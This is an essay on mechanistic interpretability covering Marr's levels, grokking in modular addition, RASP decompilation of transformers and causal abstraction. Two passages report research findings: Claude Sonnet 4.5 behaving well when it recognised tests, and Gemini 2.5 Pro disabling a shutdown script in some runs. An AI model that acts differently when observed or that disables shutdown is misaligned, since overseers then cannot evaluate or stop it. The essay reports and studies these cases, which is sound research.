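Neuroscientists have long had a framework for choosing the right level of analysis. David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry it out. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a cash register. Its task is addition, its algorithm may be adding decimal digits and carrying, and its parts may be gears or silicon. The paper argues that interpretability has concentrated on the parts and neglected the task. A researcher looking for the circuit for deception, for example, should first decide what counts as deception in a language model and when the model does it.

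Comparisons with organisms and minds suggest that a complete parts list may not be enough to explain a neural network. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in the worm *C. elegans* but have not been able to explain its behaviour from the map. Neural networks are an easier case because researchers also know the strength of every connection. The algorithm is the middle level of Marr's framework, so the framework gives no reason to stop looking for one, only a reason not to look in the parts alone.

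The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind went further and changed its goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), the team reports moving from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to solving particular safety problems with whatever method works. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had told Rob Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he no longer hoped for full reverse engineering.

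One reason was disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which the team had spent much of 2024 working on. The team measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt a model's activations from a small number of features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much a given improvement mattered. The team also tried the features on a practical task, expecting classifiers built from them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. There were other obstacles to full reverse engineering. The autoencoders always left some of the activations unexplained, and models often compensate when a researcher disables a component, which makes the result of the experiment harder to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so the computation behind one decision can extend over many runs of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see this as a limit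 on mechanistic interpretability in general, because the field explains the network, while the behaviour belongs to the larger system that the network is part of.

The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on a pair of contrasting prompts and found a direction related to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This simple method didn't require a circuit, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

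In another case the DeepMind team explained a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that the computer would shut down before it finished. In some runs the model disabled the shutdown script, which looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This is closer to psychology than to reverse engineering, because the researchers formed an explanation from what the model wrote and tested it by changing the instructions.

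Both cases are good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but they aren't evidence that the networks lack algorithms, and the team doesn't claim they are. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says it can't rule out that more time and investment would make it work. Someone could agree with the team's decision about how researchers should spend their time and still believe that every network is a program.

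### Explanatory optimism

The hope of reading networks depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. A network may use concepts that people don't yet understand. People could learn some of these with effort or a good explanation, but no explanation could make the rest, called "alien concepts", understandable. If a network relies heavily on alien concepts, interpretability can't succeed, however good its tools become.

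The strong form of the principle holds that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and aids such as notes and software. The weak form holds this only for most of the important behaviour. Both forms apply to systems within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. They give no argument for either form, but they think the field depends on the weak one.

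People can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts from neural networks. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other. They hadn't expected this feature and were confused by it at first, but it turned out to be a sensible way to detect the edge of an object against a blurred background. This example is weak evidence of how many concepts people can't learn, because researchers can only report the ones they understood.

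Ayonrinde and Jaburi also suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently capable mind can understand any other. But simulating something doesn't require understanding it. With enough paper and time, a person could do every multiplication in a language model by hand and correctly predict its next word without knowing why the model produced that word.

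How well people need to understand a model depends on what they want to do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that steering a model may take only a rough explanation, whereas making guarantees about a safety-critical system requires a very precise one. The weak principle might therefore be enough for the DeepMind team's projects but not for someone who wants to rule out every dangerous behaviour.

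### The case for full reverse engineering

Researchers who aim to read whole networks can grant that the results so far are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Amodei estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, of which Anthropic had found about 30 million in a medium-sized one. Still, he bet in April 2025 that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a real MRI scan shows activity in regions of the brain and doesn't trace thoughts neuron by neuron, so his comparison fits a top-down approach better.

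Another reply is that the apparent disorder in models comes from the tools used to study them. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant argued that models plainly have some structure, and that much of the remaining disorder might disappear once researchers can separate features in superposition. The other answered that this hope is coherent but needs its own justification. If current results are poor because of superposition, they can't also be evidence that the approach is working. DeepMind's later experience with sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed largely to deal with superposition, makes the hoped-for outcome look less likely, though it covers only one family of tools.

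Others object to judging basic research by its immediate uses. A comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* compares this to asking Newton or Darwin to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them. That is a fair criticism of funding only work with a known application, but defenders of unsuccessful research programmes could make the same argument. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds the more specific worry that when every project has to beat simpler methods on a practical task, projects will survive if they score well, whether or not they helped anyone understand the model.

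In Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5, several of the directions that Lindsey's team tried stopped the model from mentioning that it might be in a test, but didn't bring out the bad behaviour that other directions revealed. A researcher who measured only what the model said about tests would have counted these directions as successes. The team had to explore further to work out what was happening inside the model, but didn't need to reverse engineer all of it.

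Top-down methods also require researchers to know what they are looking for. For example, researchers must think of a contrast between two prompts before they can use it to find a direction. Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise its rhymes word by word. They had to trace the computation to discover that it often chose the rhyming word before starting the line. The DeepMind team agrees that sparse autoencoders are useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, and still counts finding such things among the strengths of people trained in reverse engineering.

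## What small networks trained on a single task have been found to compute

Networks trained on a single task are the best ones for checking whether training can produce a readable algorithm, because researchers know exactly what the network has to compute, can sometimes test it on every possible input, and don't have to separate one skill from thousands of others. The best-known example is a network that learned to do modular addition using a Fourier transform.

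### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, because 9 + 5 = 14 and 14 − 12 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) set the limit at 113, so that 60 + 70 = 17. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to predict the answer from two numbers and an equals sign. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing.

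The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on pairs outside the training data stayed low for thousands of epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. This late jump is known as grokking. By then the network had learned a more general method than a lookup table.

That method treats numbers as points on a circle. The 113 numbers are evenly spaced around it, so 60 lies at about 191° and 70 at about 223°. These angles add up to 414°, which is a full turn plus 54°, the angle of 17. A programmer would write `(a + b) % 113`, where `%` gives the remainder after division. The network doesn't need a separate step for this, because a full turn around the circle leads back to the same point.

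The network stores each point as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of its angle. Adding the coordinates of two points doesn't add their angles. The network has to multiply coordinates, following two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Here $\alpha = 2\pi ka/113$ and $\beta = 2\pi kb/113$ are the angles of the two numbers, and the frequency $k$ is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 112 winds around the circle. The network then compares the resulting point with the point for every possible answer $c$, which has the angle $\gamma = 2\pi kc/113$:

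$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

This equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. For any given $c$, $\cos\gamma$ and $\sin\gamma$ are constants, so the output weights can hold them.

A single circle would separate the answers poorly. With $k = 14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The network therefore uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results:

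$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

For 60 + 70, some of the scores are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

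The waves all peak together only at the right answer. The closest competitors, 33 and 1, get barely half its score. (The table counts the five waves equally, while the network gives them somewhat different weights.)

The multiplications come largely from attention. A head multiplies the values it copies by attention weights, which also depend on the input. In two of the four heads, both factors are waves of the same frequency, which gives the products the identities require. The other two heads mainly amplify the existing waves.

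The first step, converting numbers to coordinates, is a lookup table. The network stores a separate vector for each of the 113 numbers, and training has filled these vectors with the right cosines and sines, so the network looks them up instead of calculating them. The result is an algorithm in the sense that it works for thousands of pairs missing from the training data, but it could not add 114 to anything because it has no vector for 114.

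### Checking the account against the network

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves in the vectors for the numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had noticeable strength there, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, are enough to reproduce the weights from the MLP neurons to the 113 possible answers with an error below 0.55%. Most single neurons are readable too. For 433 of the 512, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

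Regular patterns in the weights could still be a by-product of some other method, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation and measured the loss. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs greatly increased the loss. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 for a network that gave all 113 answers the same probability.

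They also replaced parts of the network with formulas. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Replacing the final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines cut the loss to about a fifth of its original value. The explanation therefore leaves out part of what the network computes, including some noise, but that part contributes little or nothing to the right answers. Like the handwritten curve detectors, these replacements are better evidence than a faithfulness score alone.

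Four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights learned the same method. Each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that networks without attention also rely on Fourier features. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can lead to qualitatively different mechanisms.

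### What happens during the delay

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could track its development during training with two measurements. The first keeps only the five frequencies the network ends up using in its outputs and tests how well it performs on all pairs. The second removes those frequencies and tests how well it performs on the training pairs. The removal should make a network that adds by rotation fail, but it should barely affect one that has memorised its answers, since there is no reason for memorised answers to depend on those particular frequencies.

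In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, accuracy stayed perfect on the training pairs and poor on the rest. But removing the five frequencies increasingly damaged the training answers, so the network was gradually moving from memorised answers to calculated ones. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised part faded, which the researchers attribute to weight decay. The loss on new pairs did not drop suddenly until this phase.

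So the algorithm was in place well before the network gave right answers on new pairs, but the memorised answers were still interfering with it. Judging by test accuracy alone would have dated the change thousands of epochs too late. All five networks finished memorising at around 1,400 epochs, but the later phases varied in length, and the researchers could not predict when test accuracy would jump. They also had to know the final frequencies before they could look for them in earlier versions of the network.

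This work took a lot of manual effort for a single task. If trained networks generally contain short algorithms, researchers should be able to recover some of them automatically, but they need a language to write them in.

### RASP, a programming language for transformers

Ordinary programming languages are poorly suited to describing transformers. A Python program can repeat a step as many times as an input requires, whereas a transformer passes every input through the same number of layers. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a small language that likewise has no loops whose length depends on the input. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position in the input.

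There are two ways to make new sequences. Elementwise operations work on each position separately, as an MLP layer does. For example, adding 1 to the sequence 0, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. To move information between positions, as attention does, a program uses a pair of operations. `select` compares positions with one another and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. Two lines are enough to reverse a word:

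`flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)`

`reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)`

In "hey", the positions are 0, 1 and 2, and `length - indices - 1` gives 2, 1 and 0. So the first position selects the last, the middle one selects itself, and the last selects the first. Averaging over a single selected letter returns that letter, so the result is "yeh". A related operation counts the selected positions. If each letter selects every letter equal to it, the counts for "hello" are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, the number of times each letter occurs in the word.

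A RASP program gives an upper limit on the number of layers and heads a transformer needs for a task. One program by Weiss and colleagues, which counts how many different letters occur equally often in a string, needs two layers and three heads in total. They also trained a transformer on this task, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns like those of the program. But the training rewarded the network for matching those patterns as well as for correct answers, so the result is evidence that a transformer can run the program, not that it would learn the program from the answers alone.

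*Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. Elementwise operations become MLP layers, each pair of `select` and `aggregate` becomes an attention head, and the residual stream holds the sequences. Interpretability researchers can test their tools on these networks because they already know the algorithm each one runs. Several groups have recovered RASP programs from networks compiled with Tracr. But a tool that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, because training doesn't enforce the tidy structure that a compiler does.

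### Turning trained weights into a program

A decompiler turns a binary back into something like source code. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, built one for small transformers of the same type as GPT-2. The networks got no special training to make them readable.

The first step translates the whole network into a dialect of RASP without simplifying anything. At the start, the residual stream at each position is the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. A head compares two positions by multiplying their sums, which gives four products (token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position). Each product becomes a `select` line. A network with one layer and one head becomes 13 lines: four to select, two to aggregate, one for the MLP, five to convert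 the variables into scores, and one to turn the scores into a prediction.

Transformers usually contain layer normalization, which rescales activations by an amount that depends on how widely they are spread. Huang and colleagues prove that the translated program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if a fixed rescaling would work equally well. In practice, they replace layer normalization with a fixed rescaling and check whether the network still behaves almost the same.

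An exact translation is no easier to understand than the weights, and for deeper networks it is enormous. If the translation gives each MLP input its own line and each layer has four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, then 200, then 2,000. In the fourth layer, the four heads each compare 2,000 variables with 2,000 variables, and these comparisons take up 16 million of the program's 16,201,616 lines.

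The second step removes parts of the program by replacing them with constants, searching for a small set of remaining parts that still reproduces the network's outputs. The method never writes out the full program. It starts with the connections between whole heads and MLP layers, so that one deletion can remove thousands of lines, then moves to single lines.

In the last step, the method replaces the remaining tables of numbers, where possible, with entries from a library of known operations, such as "select the same token" or "select the previous position". Similarly, reverse engineers save time by recognising standard library functions in a binary. A decompilation counts as successful if the final program gives the same answers as the network at every position that matters for the task, on at least 90% of inputs.

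### Sixteen million lines cut to three

One of the tasks was to name the most frequent letter in a string. For the network with four layers and four heads in each, the method cut the 16,201,616 lines to three. In words, they are:

1. Take the share of each token in the input so far.
2. Use the shares of the letters as scores and ignore the special markers.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

In the string "banana", with a marker before it and another after it, "a" has a share of 3/8, "n" has 2/8, "b" has 1/8, and the two markers have 2/8 together. The letter "a" has the highest score and is the answer. The program does not depend on the length of the string. A one-layer network, whose full translation has 56 lines, was reduced to an equivalent three-line program. The larger network had 16 heads and four MLP layers, but a single averaging step was enough to reproduce what it did. All ten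 networks that the researchers trained on this task from different random starts gave the same program.

The program for sorting is less like one that a person would write. The network reads "10 15 4 9" and must write "4 9 10 15". At each step, the program gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the one it just wrote, then writes the number with the most weight. It stops when no larger number is left, without ever arranging the list as a whole. The program is also less accurate than the one for the most frequent letter, and it agrees with the network on about 90% of inputs.

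This reading is automated to varying degrees. In Huang and colleagues' published programs, the library accounts for 34% of the `select` operations and 19% of the MLP operations. People have to work out what the rest do by studying grids of numbers. These grids are easier to read than raw weights because their rows and columns usually stand for tokens or positions, but even a three-line program can have much of its detail in a grid.

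### Longer inputs and shorter programs

The researchers trained every network on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 150. They did this because of a conjecture, which goes back to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), that a transformer trained on short inputs will also work on longer ones if the task has a short RASP program. This is plausible because a line such as "take the share of each token" works at any length, while rules for each of the first 50 positions don't cover position 51. The conjecture is about which programs exist for a task, and decompilation can check whether the networks actually run them.

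Huang and colleagues used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as copying, sorting and addition, and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule, and the network had to say at each step which symbols could come next. Taking the network that coped best with long inputs for each task, the results were:

| Type of task | Worked on long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Failed on long inputs | Of these, decompiled |
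|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Differences in size don't explain why the method works on some networks and fails on others. For example, two networks with two layers both learned to copy a list backwards without mistakes at the lengths they were trained on. The method recovered a program from the one that still got 99% of the longest lists right, but failed on the other, which got none of them right.

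The link between working on long inputs and being decompiled was not perfect when the researchers trained ten networks per task from different random starts. On a task that interleaves three strings of bits, they decompiled two networks, although none of the ten worked on long inputs. On another task, all ten worked on long inputs, but the researchers could decompile only seven. These exceptions may partly reflect the cut-offs, since a network had to reach at least 90% to count as working or as decompiled.

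### What a failed decompilation means

When the method finds no program, the network may be using a mix of heuristics that no short program describes, or it may be running a short program that the method missed. Huang and colleagues favour the first explanation for networks that fail on long inputs, and regard those failures as a finding about transformers rather than a weakness of their method. They accept that the method can miss programs, but think this is uncommon.

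Some of their results suggest more caution. For formal languages of correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth, the method recovered similar programs at depths 2, 4 and 12 but failed at depth 3, even though the network scored 100% on long inputs. A short program for depth 3 exists, because the one for depth 4 needs only a different number. The method failed because it could not replace layer normalization with a fixed step in this network. The same problem explains the other four languages on which a network worked but the method failed. Those networks may use the rescaling in layer normalization to compute something more complicated, or they may compute something simple in a form that the method can't translate.

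The test is also harder to pass for networks that fail on long inputs, because the program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including its mistakes, which seldom follow a short rule. To measure this effect, the researchers took six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 and poor beyond it, and required a match only up to length 50. Three of them became decompilable. So part of the connection between succeeding on long inputs and having a short program comes from how the researchers measured success. The other three still could not be decompiled, which makes them the best candidates for networks that do a task well on short inputs without a simple program.

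Three of the failures are weak evidence for or against either explanation because the networks had not mastered the task. The best addition network got only half of the short sums right.

A network that works on long inputs can still have a weakness that the tests miss. In one of the five cases where decompilation failed, the network had to recognize strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. This requires finding the most recent 0 or 1, however far back it is, and the proportions of the symbols don't contain that information. Theory predicts that a version of RASP based on counting cannot express this rule. The network nevertheless scored 100%, but Huang and colleagues note that they did not test it on strings designed to be especially difficult. The failed decompilation may therefore correctly indicate that the network has not fully learned the rule.

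### Tasks that people already know how to solve

Researchers looking for readable algorithms choose tasks where they expect to find them. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that RASP is limited to tasks for which a person can write a solution, and they don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in it. Huang and colleagues took most of their tasks from earlier work on length generalisation, which had already proposed programs for several of them. They also tried many training settings for each task and kept the network that performed best on long inputs. Eight successes out of eight is a good result for those tasks, but it doesn't show how often networks in general contain short programs.

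*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) looks at other arithmetic operations with wrap-around, such as multiplication and polynomials. It describes exact analysis of the networks' circuits as challenging because not all of these operations have a known algorithm to compare with. Instead it measures properties such as how far the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, and reports that these measures track the progress of grokking. Such measurements show that a network has some regular structure, but not what the network does with it.

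A network trained on a task that people know how to solve may not solve it in the expected way. The obvious way to add two numbers modulo 113 is to add them and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used a different algorithm, which people could still read. The small networks therefore show that ordinary training sometimes produces an algorithm that people can write down and check, including one they did not have in mind, but they are poor evidence of how common this is.

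### Exact answers without a loop

The network's method for nested brackets also differs from the obvious one. The program that Huang and colleagues recovered for depth 4 computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and start markers in the string so far, then compares them, without a loop or a running depth. A programmer would go through the string from left to right and keep a running depth, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one. A transformer with one or two layers can't take 150 steps in a row.

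Each string has a start marker because the shares of opening and closing brackets don't give the depth on their own. There is always exactly one marker, so its share can be used as the unit. After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, there are four tokens including the marker. Opening brackets make up 1/2 of them, closing brackets 1/4 and the marker 1/4. The difference between the opening and closing shares is 1/4, which equals the marker's share, so the depth is 1. Another opening bracket is allowed because the difference is less than four times the marker's share, and a closing bracket is allowed because the difference is greater than zero. The string can end only when the opening and closing shares are equal.

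Comparing the total numbers of opening and closing brackets gives the same answers as the loop for correctly nested strings. It would also treat a closing bracket followed by an opening one as balanced, but the training data contained no such strings.

The same idea extends beyond brackets to finite automata, simple machines that are always in one of a fixed number of states and change state with each symbol they read. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three rooms, one step left or right at a time, and stays put if it hits an end wall. The natural program follows the robot step by step, so 128 moves take 128 steps. Another program could combine moves. Two moves to the right take the robot to room 3 from any starting room, so a single table listing the final room for each starting room can replace both moves. The program could build such tables for all neighbouring pairs of moves at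 once, then combine those tables in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 128 moves.

In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can exactly reproduce any finite automaton in this way, with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. For many automata, a fixed number of layers is enough. In their experiments, shallow transformers learned such solutions through ordinary training, although the solutions could fail on unfamiliar inputs. A "shortcut" here is a method with fewer steps, not a heuristic that works only some of the time. Someone reverse engineering a network can easily miss the difference. Seven rounds of pairing handle at most 128 moves, so a network limited to seven rounds would fail on longer inputs, as a collection of heuristics would, even though it ran an exact algorithm on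 every input it was trained for.

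## Whether a network has one correct description as a program

When Huang and colleagues reduced a four-layer network to a three-line program, they checked that the program gave the same answers as the network. Other programs might also have given those answers, so the check doesn't establish which program the network runs, or whether only one program correctly describes it. Philosophers faced an extreme version of this problem when debating whether the mind is a computer program.

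### A rock that runs every program

In a 1988 book, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) goes through the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, a rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because the radiation and gravity reaching it keep changing. We can therefore label its conditions during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "A" and its conditions during the other three "B". The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, just like a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. A similar mapping exists for any sequence of states. If running a program required only such a mapping, it would be true but uninformative to say that a network runs an algorithm.

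Chalmers replied that the rock matches a single run of the machine and lacks the rest of its structure. A program also determines what would happen from states that never came up, so a system implements it only if it *would* move to the right next state from any of them. Nothing guarantees this for the rock. If conditions around it had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a state that the mapping doesn't cover.

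Chalmers himself pointed out that this requirement is still too weak. A device might output 0 for every number it receives, while a program tests whether each number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. If the device also has a memory that records all its inputs and a dial with many settings, every history of inputs leaves it in a different state, so a mapping can label each state with the stage the prime tester would have reached. All the "would" statements are then true, although the device never tests a number. To fix this, Chalmers described a program's state as a set of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. Very few physical systems satisfy this for a complex program.

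Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker form of Putnam's claim. He argued that over a limited time every open system reproduces the steps of a program running on one particular input, and he thought this was enough to show that feelings can't be explained as computation. It isn't enough for interpretability, because researchers can't use a record of one run to predict what the network will do with the next input.

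### Swapping one variable

Causal abstraction is the modern form of Chalmers's reply. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose it as a common language for patching, sparse autoencoders and most of the field's other methods. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect it to the older debate. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables, with a rule for computing each one from others. A network implements the algorithm if changing the network has the same effect as making the corresponding change to the algorithm:

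$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ the algorithm, $i$ a change to the network and $\omega(i)$ the matching change to the algorithm. The mapping $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables.

Suppose the input is two pairs of numbers, each 0 or 1, and the task is to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. One algorithm for this has three variables: whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two answers agree. An interchange intervention is a form of patching that runs the algorithm on one input, the base, but gives one variable the value it has on another input, the source.

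| Run | First pair matches | Second pair matches | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1 and 0, 1 | yes | no | no |
| Source: 1, 0 and 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
| Base, with the second variable from the source | yes | yes | yes |

Both of the original runs end in "no", so the "yes" in the last row can't be a copy of either result. A network that implements the algorithm has to produce the same "yes" after the matching swap. The following one, simplified from an example by Geiger and colleagues, has four neurons and an output $y$ that is 0 for "yes":

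$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),\quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$$

$$h_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4),\quad h_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

$$y = |h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4|$$

The base input gives the neurons the values 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the source gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. Both make $y$ equal to 1. Copying $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the source into the base run makes all four values 0, so $y$ becomes 0, as the algorithm predicts. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps whose output matches the algorithm's prediction. With large language models, researchers can test only a sample of swaps and usually aim for an approximate match, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

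In trained networks, the algorithm's variables seldom correspond to individual neurons. Geiger and colleagues report that a network trained on a version of this task didn't match the algorithm neuron by neuron, but did after a rotation, which describes the same activations along new axes. Distributed alignment search finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. Because this fits the mapping to the hypothesis, a good match might reflect the mapping's flexibility instead of the network's structure.

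### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

A network can have more than one consistent description even without a flexible mapping. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, for a total of about 45,500.

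They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each could be running. Swapping variables confirmed both algorithms perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the neurons.

These numbers are large partly because every interpretation had to use variables with only two values. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", and an AND gate if 1 does too. Both labels fit the activations, but "it adds its inputs" describes the neuron better than either. Three such neurons would allow eight combinations of labels. So not all 45,500 interpretations are serious alternatives, but a better vocabulary for describing neurons would not explain why 85 different circuits perform the task.

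As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. The decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates, so it may not extend to language models, which have many tasks to fit in.

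Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They also question whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

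### When the mapping does the computing

A flexible mapping can make a network appear to have a variable that it lacks. Geiger and colleagues give an example using the task of comparing pairs. Suppose a circuit computes whether the first pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four inputs. It has no step for the second pair. But an experimenter can define "the second pair matches" as "the circuit's two results are equal", because the results are equal exactly when the second pair matches. To set this invented variable to "yes", the experimenter makes the final answer equal to the result for the first pair. The output then changes as the three-variable algorithm predicts, because the experimenter has put the correct answer there.

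Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping between network and algorithm can be any reversible function, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit, that its activations differ for every input, and that each layer can produce every output. Because the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute the answer the algorithm requires and find activations that produce it.

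One set of experiments used a standard test sentence: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the names appear, and the experiments trained mappings between this algorithm and Pythia language models. With non-linear mappings, the accuracy of the swaps reached 100% even on models whose weights were still random. Those models can't do the task, so the ability to do it must have come from the mapping.

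By contrast, simpler mappings restricted to rotations came close to a perfect match with a 410-million-weight model only after the model had been trained, and the match improved roughly in step with the model's progress on the task. The elaborate mappings also failed on names they hadn't been trained on. An algorithm for this task should work for any name, so this failure is good evidence that the mappings had memorised cases.

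Geiger and colleagues draw a milder conclusion from the theorem than Sutter and colleagues, who call unrestricted causal abstraction vacuous. They accept that the network implements all of these algorithms, since each mapping lets an experimenter control the output. But they don't think every such claim is explanatory, even if it is true. In practice, both groups agree that researchers need a further standard for choosing between mappings.

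### What justifies a restriction

Researchers usually allow only linear mappings, including rotations. One reason is that each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can extract in one step a variable that lies along a direction, but probably not one that requires a ten-layer mapping.

Geiger and colleagues add a reason based on prediction. A good mapping should let researchers predict what a network will do with new kinds of input. In the same way, if a child can compare pairs of shapes and faces by the three-variable algorithm, the same algorithm should work for arrows as soon as the child can tell up from down. They cite evidence that variables found with linear mappings help predict how models behave on variants of a task. Prediction is a better justification than tidiness because an experiment can show that a mapping fails to predict a network's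 behavior.

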